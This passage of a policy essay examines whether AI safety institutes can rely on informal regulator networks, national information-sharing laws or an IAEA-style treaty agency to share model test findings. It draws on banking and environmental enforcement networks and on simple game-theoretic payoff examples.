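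The European Commission's powers are closer to those of an environmental inspectorate. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it directly, and Bucknall and colleagues note that it may appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. In principle, it could appoint a specialist from another country's institute, subject to the Act's rules on independence and confidentiality. That specialist would act under the Commission's authority, much as an authorised companion enters a site with an English inspector. But the Commission's power is mainly for supervising models on the EU market, so an expert who wants to test a model months before its release will usually still need the developer's invitation.

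## How regulator networks fail, and when they need law behind them

Most AI institutes have no right of entry, so they need their agreements with developers and with one another to hold even when a finding embarrasses someone. Legal scholars have argued for years about whether informal networks can keep such agreements in force.

### Verdier's argument

In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, Verdier accepts that networks work well when their members want the same thing. He expects trouble when a common rule would burden some members more than others, or when a member can gain by quietly breaking a rule it has accepted.

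His explanation is that regulators answer to ministers, legislators and courts at home, so they cannot pursue the best global policy for its own sake. They also have little to bargain with. A government negotiating a treaty can give way on fishing to get something on trade, but a bank supervisor can offer only concessions on banking. Network members therefore tend to settle disputes by weakening the standard or accepting the one powerful states prefer. Afterwards, nobody in the network can check whether members apply the standard, or make them apply it.

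Verdier looked at networks in competition law, securities and banking. Competition agencies reduced delays and inconsistencies when several of them reviewed the same merger, and securities regulators in developed markets helped one another pursue fraud. Relations with offshore financial centres were much worse, because many of them attract business with lax rules. Powerful countries eventually pressured these centres through other bodies, such as the OECD.

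The Basel Committee, a network of bank supervisors, is his most worrying case because it started so well. Its accord on capital, the cushion banks must hold against losses, raised capital levels around the world in the early 1990s. Banks then gradually persuaded their national regulators to apply it more loosely, and the committee could do almost nothing about it.

### Two decisions with different incentives

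A numerical example shows the difference between Verdier's easy and hard cases. Suppose institutes A and B must each choose between two formats for recording test results. If they choose the same one, they can compare their results, which is worth 3 units to each. If they choose different ones, neither gains anything. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B uses format 1 | B uses format 2 |
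|---|---|---|
| A uses format 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| A uses format 2 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Once two regulators have settled on a format, neither has a reason to switch. They need a meeting and perhaps a shared document, but no enforcement.

Now suppose each institute has found a weakness in a model made by a company in its own country. Each institute gains 3 units from receiving the other's finding and loses 2 from disclosing its own, because the company complains to a minister and may refuse the next test.

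| | B discloses | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A discloses | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| A withholds | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

Both institutes would be better off if both disclosed. But each gains 2 units by withholding, whatever the other does, so both withhold. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A declaration in which both promise to share does not change the payoffs.

### What the defenders of networks reply

Robert Ahdieh, a law professor, thinks Verdier gives up on networks too early. In *Coordination and Conflict* (2015), he points out that members can disagree and still have a strong interest in reaching the same result. If regulator A invented format 1 and regulator B invented format 2, both using format 1 might be worth 4 to A and 2 to B, and the values would be reversed if both used format 2. Each will push for its own format, and may bluff, but B would still rather use A's format than have no common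 one. B's choice depends on what it expects A to do, and regular meetings help officials judge that. Ahdieh's example is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which resisted international accounting standards for years but gradually came to accept them as they became more likely to dominate.

This reply works for most disputes about test methods. It fails if a common format would make B's national champion look so bad that B would prefer no common format at all. Ahdieh accepts that some conflicts turn into a prisoner's dilemma, in which someone has to change the incentives.

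Repeated dealings can partly change an institute's incentive to withhold findings. Suppose that each exchange is worth 1 unit to an institute, that there is a 90 per cent chance of another after each one, and that an institute caught withholding a finding never receives anything again. Future exchanges are then worth 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ and so on, or 9 units in total. If disclosing a routine finding would do the institute 2 units of harm, it will disclose the finding rather than risk losing those exchanges. It will still withhold a finding whose disclosure would do it 10 units of harm, and the most damaging findings are often the ones its partners most need.

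The threat also works only if partners notice the withholding. An inspector in Antwerp may see that Bremen missed a trailer, but an institute usually cannot tell whether its partner found nothing or withheld what it found. If partners notice only one withheld finding in ten, the expected loss from withholding falls from 9 units to 0.9, and an institute gains by withholding even routine findings.

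Reputation might help here. Slaughter argues that networks spread news about which officials are competent and trustworthy, and that members could reserve committee places for those with good reputations. But she acknowledges that countries dislike censuring one another, partly because they fear retaliation, and that it is hard to imagine regulators expelling a colleague's agency. She places more hope in controlling admission, since governments will accept demanding conditions to join a group that gives them status. The other members of the AI institutes' network could hardly punish the US Center by excluding it, because they need its access to American developers more than it needs them.

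Slaughter also expects officials in small groups to adopt shared professional standards. Her clearest example is the Basel Committee, which at the time met four times a year, limited each country to two representatives and relied on peer pressure. But in Verdier's account, the committee's capital rules eroded. Peer pressure evidently worked for a while, until pressure from banks outweighed it.

Another defence of networks is that critics compare them with an ideal. *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, a 2009 post on the law blog Opinio Juris, asks whether networks fail any more often than treaties and courts do, and describes several of the grandest treaty institutions as ossified. The question is fair, and Verdier's three case studies cannot answer it. But the post concedes that the main financial networks had almost no response to the 2008 crisis, when political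 leaders in the G20 took over, and it supports networks only with reservations.

### Early signs of trouble

An organiser can often see a network weakening long before a member leaves. The signs and remedies below are drawn from Verdier's argument and the experience of environmental networks, applied here to AI institutes.

| Failure | Early sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A leading member withdraws or changes priorities | It sends more junior staff, misses deadlines or stops publishing | Divide working groups, records and funding among several members |
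| Members share only harmless material | Everything in the shared folder could go on a public website | Keep a log of withheld findings by type and reason; exchange sensitive ones in smaller groups |
| Developers stop cooperating | Tests get shorter, models arrive later and questions go unanswered | Agreements lasting several years, published refusals and, if those fail, a legal right of access |
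| The group becomes too close to industry | Findings become milder after developers read the drafts; staff leave to work for them | Keep both drafts for an outside reviewer; set a waiting period before staff can join a developer |
| The public cannot see what was decided | Statements list topics but no decisions or disagreements | Publish decisions, dissents and the types of material withheld |
| Members without frontier developers only receive | The same two institutes design every test | Pay for travel, and give other members tests that need their local knowledge |

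The environmental networks have the most experience with losing a leading supporter. IMPEL survived the Commission's suspension of its budget, but it still depends on the Commission for funding. According to ISPRA, the Italian environmental research institute where IMPEL's chair works, the network has now secured more than €5 million from the Commission for 2025 to 2027. The chair called this the largest contribution IMPEL had ever received.

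The effect of losing American support is harder to establish. ELI lists the US EPA among INECE's current members, so there is no sign that the agency has left, but the list does not show how much money or staff time the EPA still contributes. The Asian Environmental Compliance and Enforcement Network (AECEN) was more exposed. In 2009 its secretariat had support from the Asian Development Bank and the US aid agency USAID. The US government closed USAID in 2025, but nobody seems to have published an account of how this affected the network, or whether it still relied on USAID by then.

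A treaty would not have guaranteed American support either. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations (Lee, Amiri and Webber, 2026, *U.S. Exits UN Climate Bodies, 66 International Organizations*). They included the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, a ratified treaty. Its members must give a year's notice before leaving, so the others at least have time to prepare. The AI institutes could prepare for a member's departure without a treaty by agreeing now who would keep the shared test software and records.

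INECE and IMPEL both came to exchange mostly harmless material. This was tolerable for waste because police and customs had their own channels for sensitive information. AI institutes have no equivalent channels for dangerous findings about a model, so if their network exchanges only harmless material, those findings may not be shared at all.

A factory cannot lawfully turn an inspector away, so environmental regulation offers no good parallel for developers who stop cooperating. The evidence comes from AI. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute, and an agreement with only the developers would not have prevented that request.

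The best evidence on closeness to industry again comes from banking. In Verdier's account, banks essentially drove the Basel Committee's second accord, which tied capital rules to the banks' internal methods of managing risk. He wrote after the financial crisis had exposed the flaws in that approach. AI institutes face a similar temptation to rely on developers, who know their models best and often suggest how to test them. Researchers do not appear to have studied whether INECE or IMPEL ever grew too close to the companies their members regulate.

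Secrecy is a more awkward problem, because some of it is useful. IMPEL's experts can settle their differences in private before the General Assembly votes, but the public can learn little from the minutes about what they argued over. The AI institutes can keep such conversations private and still publish their decisions and who disagreed. No environmental study seems to have measured whether such openness makes officials less candid.

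IMPEL's experience with unequal members is clearer, since agencies from north-western Europe were overrepresented. Slaughter adds that officials who go abroad to teach often learn from the people they train, and that a country may have good reasons for rejecting the imported model. This supports giving real work to members without frontier developers, but it does not give them bargaining power. Two institutes that each have developers at home can sustain repeated exchange because each can threaten to withhold its findings about them. Kenya cannot make that threat because it has no frontier developer of its own.

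### Little evidence of effects on compliance

People who defend or criticise regulator networks rarely know whether the networks make anyone obey the law. Andonova and Tuta (2014) address this question most closely in *Transnational Networks and Paths to EU Environmental Compliance*, which studies how Bulgaria and Romania complied with EU biodiversity law after joining the Union. They argue that, on balance, transnational environmental networks gave officials and campaigners more capacity and political leverage. The networks could help authorities manage their new duties and help people enforce them. Case studies of two countries can make this plausible, but they cannot show how much worse compliance would have been without the networks.

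*Fit for purpose?* (2019) assesses how well the European network of environmental prosecutors produced new solutions to shared problems, but prosecutors may not use those solutions. Soares measured contacts rather than compliance. The accounts from IMPEL's peer-review hosts and the violation rates from the port campaigns can't supply the missing evidence either.

There appears to be no study showing that INECE or IMPEL measurably reduced pollution or illegal shipments. The AI institutes' network has improved its members' test methods, but nobody has shown that a developer made a model safer because of information one institute shared with another.

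The environmental networks could get better evidence without using much of their inspectors' time. IMPEL could randomly choose half of a set of ports to receive new training this year, train the other half next year, and open randomly chosen containers in both halves. Detecting a fall in the share of illegal shipments from 20 to 15 per cent would take about 900 inspections in each half, and somewhat more because loads at the same port resemble each other. At four to eight hours per inspection, the total is roughly four to nine years of one inspector's working time, a small amount when shared among many countries.

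There are too few AI institutes for an experiment like this. Instead, they could record, for each finding they send, whether the recipient ran a new test, changed a safeguard or did nothing, and how long any response took. These records would show fairly quickly if nobody was using the findings, though they would not prove that the network prevents harm.

### The case for staying informal

Supporters of an informal network can argue that the institutes now mostly do the kind of work Verdier thinks networks do well. The institutes are still learning how to test agents and grade their answers. If lawmakers wrote these methods into law now, the law would probably include some mistakes. California's incident-reporting threshold, for example, turned out not to cover the Hugging Face breach. IMPEL's members had years to use their inspection criteria before similar ones became binding.

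Informal arrangements have also produced access that no law required. The British institute has tested unreleased models for two years without any power to demand them. A developer that cooperates voluntarily can send engineers to explain a strange result, but it may respond through lawyers if compelled. A network can also change its plans at its next meeting, without the renegotiation a treaty would require.

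*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) offers some theoretical support for this view. Mengesha sees preparation for AI emergencies as a public good: everyone benefits, but the costs fall on the few who slow down or keep staff in reserve, so too little of it happens. Even so, he suggests that transparency without legal commitment may be enough to improve coordination substantially. He proposes a registry where developers, cloud companies and governments file plans for what they would do if a certain event occurred, so that each can prepare with the others' plans in mind.

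Mengesha also cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players had to contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe. When they did not know exactly how much was needed, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it. A network that established which capabilities are dangerous could therefore make later bargains easier, even if it had no powers of its own.

However, his registry is less informal than it seems. A public authority would run it, good plans could earn lighter regulation, and companies might have to post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. All of these would change the payoffs, and most would need a law or a contract.

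### The case for national sharing laws

A country can change the payoffs in the disclosure example by itself. Suppose its law requires the institute to send serious findings to named partners, and penalties and scandal now reduce the institute's payoff from withholding one by 3 units. If the partner discloses, the institute gets 1 unit by disclosing and 0 by withholding. If the partner withholds, the institute gets −2 by disclosing and −3 by withholding, so disclosing is better in both cases. The official can also tell an angry company that the law left no choice.

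This approach has the best record in environmental regulation. Inspectors used powers they already had at home to pass on warnings and return illegal waste, and the networks made those powers more useful. The approach also suits frontier AI, because a few countries host nearly all the leading developers. If just a handful of legislatures required developers to report to their home authority and allowed that authority to share the information with other regulators, most frontier models would be covered.

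Legislators face the same dilemma as the institutes. If a country requires its institute to share information but its partner's institute shares nothing, the country gets a payoff of −2, and its companies will object. The law can avoid this by requiring disclosure only to countries with an equivalent law. Ahdieh describes a similar proposal for securities by Chris Brummer, a scholar of financial regulation, who favors "governmental clubs" that admit only countries meeting a high standard over networks open to all. One of Brummer's examples is an agreement among securities regulators to share enforcement information. For the AI institutes, this could mean a small inner group whose members all have a sharing law, within a larger network that works on methods.

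A national law still depends on the government that applies it. Officials can interpret "serious" narrowly, and foreign partners have no right to inspect their files. US law would matter most, but the federal government still relies on demands and voluntary practices. If Congress passed nothing, an inner group might consist of the EU and a few allies with little information to share about American models.

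### The case for an international agency

Supporters of a treaty argue that the events of September 2026 show why national law is not enough. A government that sees its AI companies as a strategic asset has reasons to hide their failures and keep foreign testers out. In their view, only an agency with its own right to inspect could check whether Washington or Beijing was telling the truth, and only a treaty could give it that right. Even without penalties, inspectors would make it harder to hide a finding. In the example of repeated dealings, withholding a routine finding is no longer worthwhile once the chance of discovery exceeds about 22 per cent.

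The usual model for an international AI agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how an AI version could develop in five steps. Governments would first evaluate frontier models, then build up the network of AI institutes, agree on safeguards at AI summits, begin to monitor compliance, and finally try out inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA, the agency would both help countries get access to the technology and its benefits and check on them.

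Belfield proposes to solve the enforcement problem by controlling access to advanced chips. Under a second agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries could import the chips only if the agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. Belfield argues that such controls could work better for chips than they do for nuclear goods. Each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the supply chain for AI chips have only one to three.

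The plan assumes that the most capable models will still need enormous numbers of chips. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less attractive if developers could train these models with better algorithms or spread the work over many small sites. He also expects the institutions to take years or decades to build. The nuclear precedent supports this expectation, since the IAEA began work in 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only in 1970. A treaty also does not bind a government determined to leave. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the treaty the following month.

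Other proposals for a global body are less ambitious or less specific about powers. In October 2026 Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, called for an independent global body on AI, in addition to his pilot for incident reports. Such a body could be a panel of scientists or an inspectorate. The difference matters because governments could still withhold their findings from a panel, even if it gave smaller countries an assessment they trusted more than one from Washington or London.

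An opinion article on Singapore Law Watch in 2026 proposed an agency that would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments build expertise and provide a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. The agency would build on the AI institutes' network and start with a coalition of willing states, because waiting for every country would mean "paralysis". It would not license every model, and it would be closer to a well-funded network than to the IAEA. It would address the shortage of staff and the exclusion of poorer countries, but not the reluctance to disclose a finding that hurts a domestic company.

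### The facts on which they part

The three camps agree on more than you would expect from their slogans. Belfield wants to develop the network as a step towards an agency, and supporters of an informal network mostly say that it is enough *for now*. The camps still disagree about several facts, some of which the institutes could investigate.

Whether new laws are needed depends partly on how much the institutes withhold from each other. If they already share nearly all their important findings, new laws would add little. To find out, the members could appoint an auditor they all trust to compare a random sample of each institute's findings with what it sent to its partners. If only embarrassing results were missing, that would confirm Verdier's prediction. If an institute refused the audit, its partners could treat the refusal as some evidence that it was withholding findings.

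They also disagree about how home governments will behave when a domestic company has something to lose. The White House reportedly reversed its request to OpenAI and Anthropic within three weeks. Supporters of informality can cite this as evidence that quiet pressure from an ally works, and their critics can reply that the British institute should never have depended on such pressure. One case cannot settle the disagreement, and several more would be much more informative, particularly if they involved countries with less influence in Washington than Britain has.

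The effect of legal duties on candour is easier to study because some developers now report to the EU under binding rules and to other authorities voluntarily. Researchers with access to both sets of reports could compare how soon companies sent them, how much they explained and what they left out. If the compulsory reports are consistently later and less informative, national laws will need stronger protection for companies that are open about their mistakes.

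The case for a treaty depends mainly on whether dangerous models still require large data centres and whether the United States and China would let foreign officials into them. Without such data centres, inspectors would have little to inspect. At present there is little sign that the two countries would allow inspections, and an agency that neither joined could not examine most frontier models.

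The camps also disagree about timing. Someone who expects a catastrophe within two years has little use for an institution that takes ten years to build, but may also doubt that voluntary sharing will last even two years. National laws seem better on that timescale, because California and the EU already have reporting duties that they could extend to cover sharing abroad. Regulators can work on the common test methods in the meantime.
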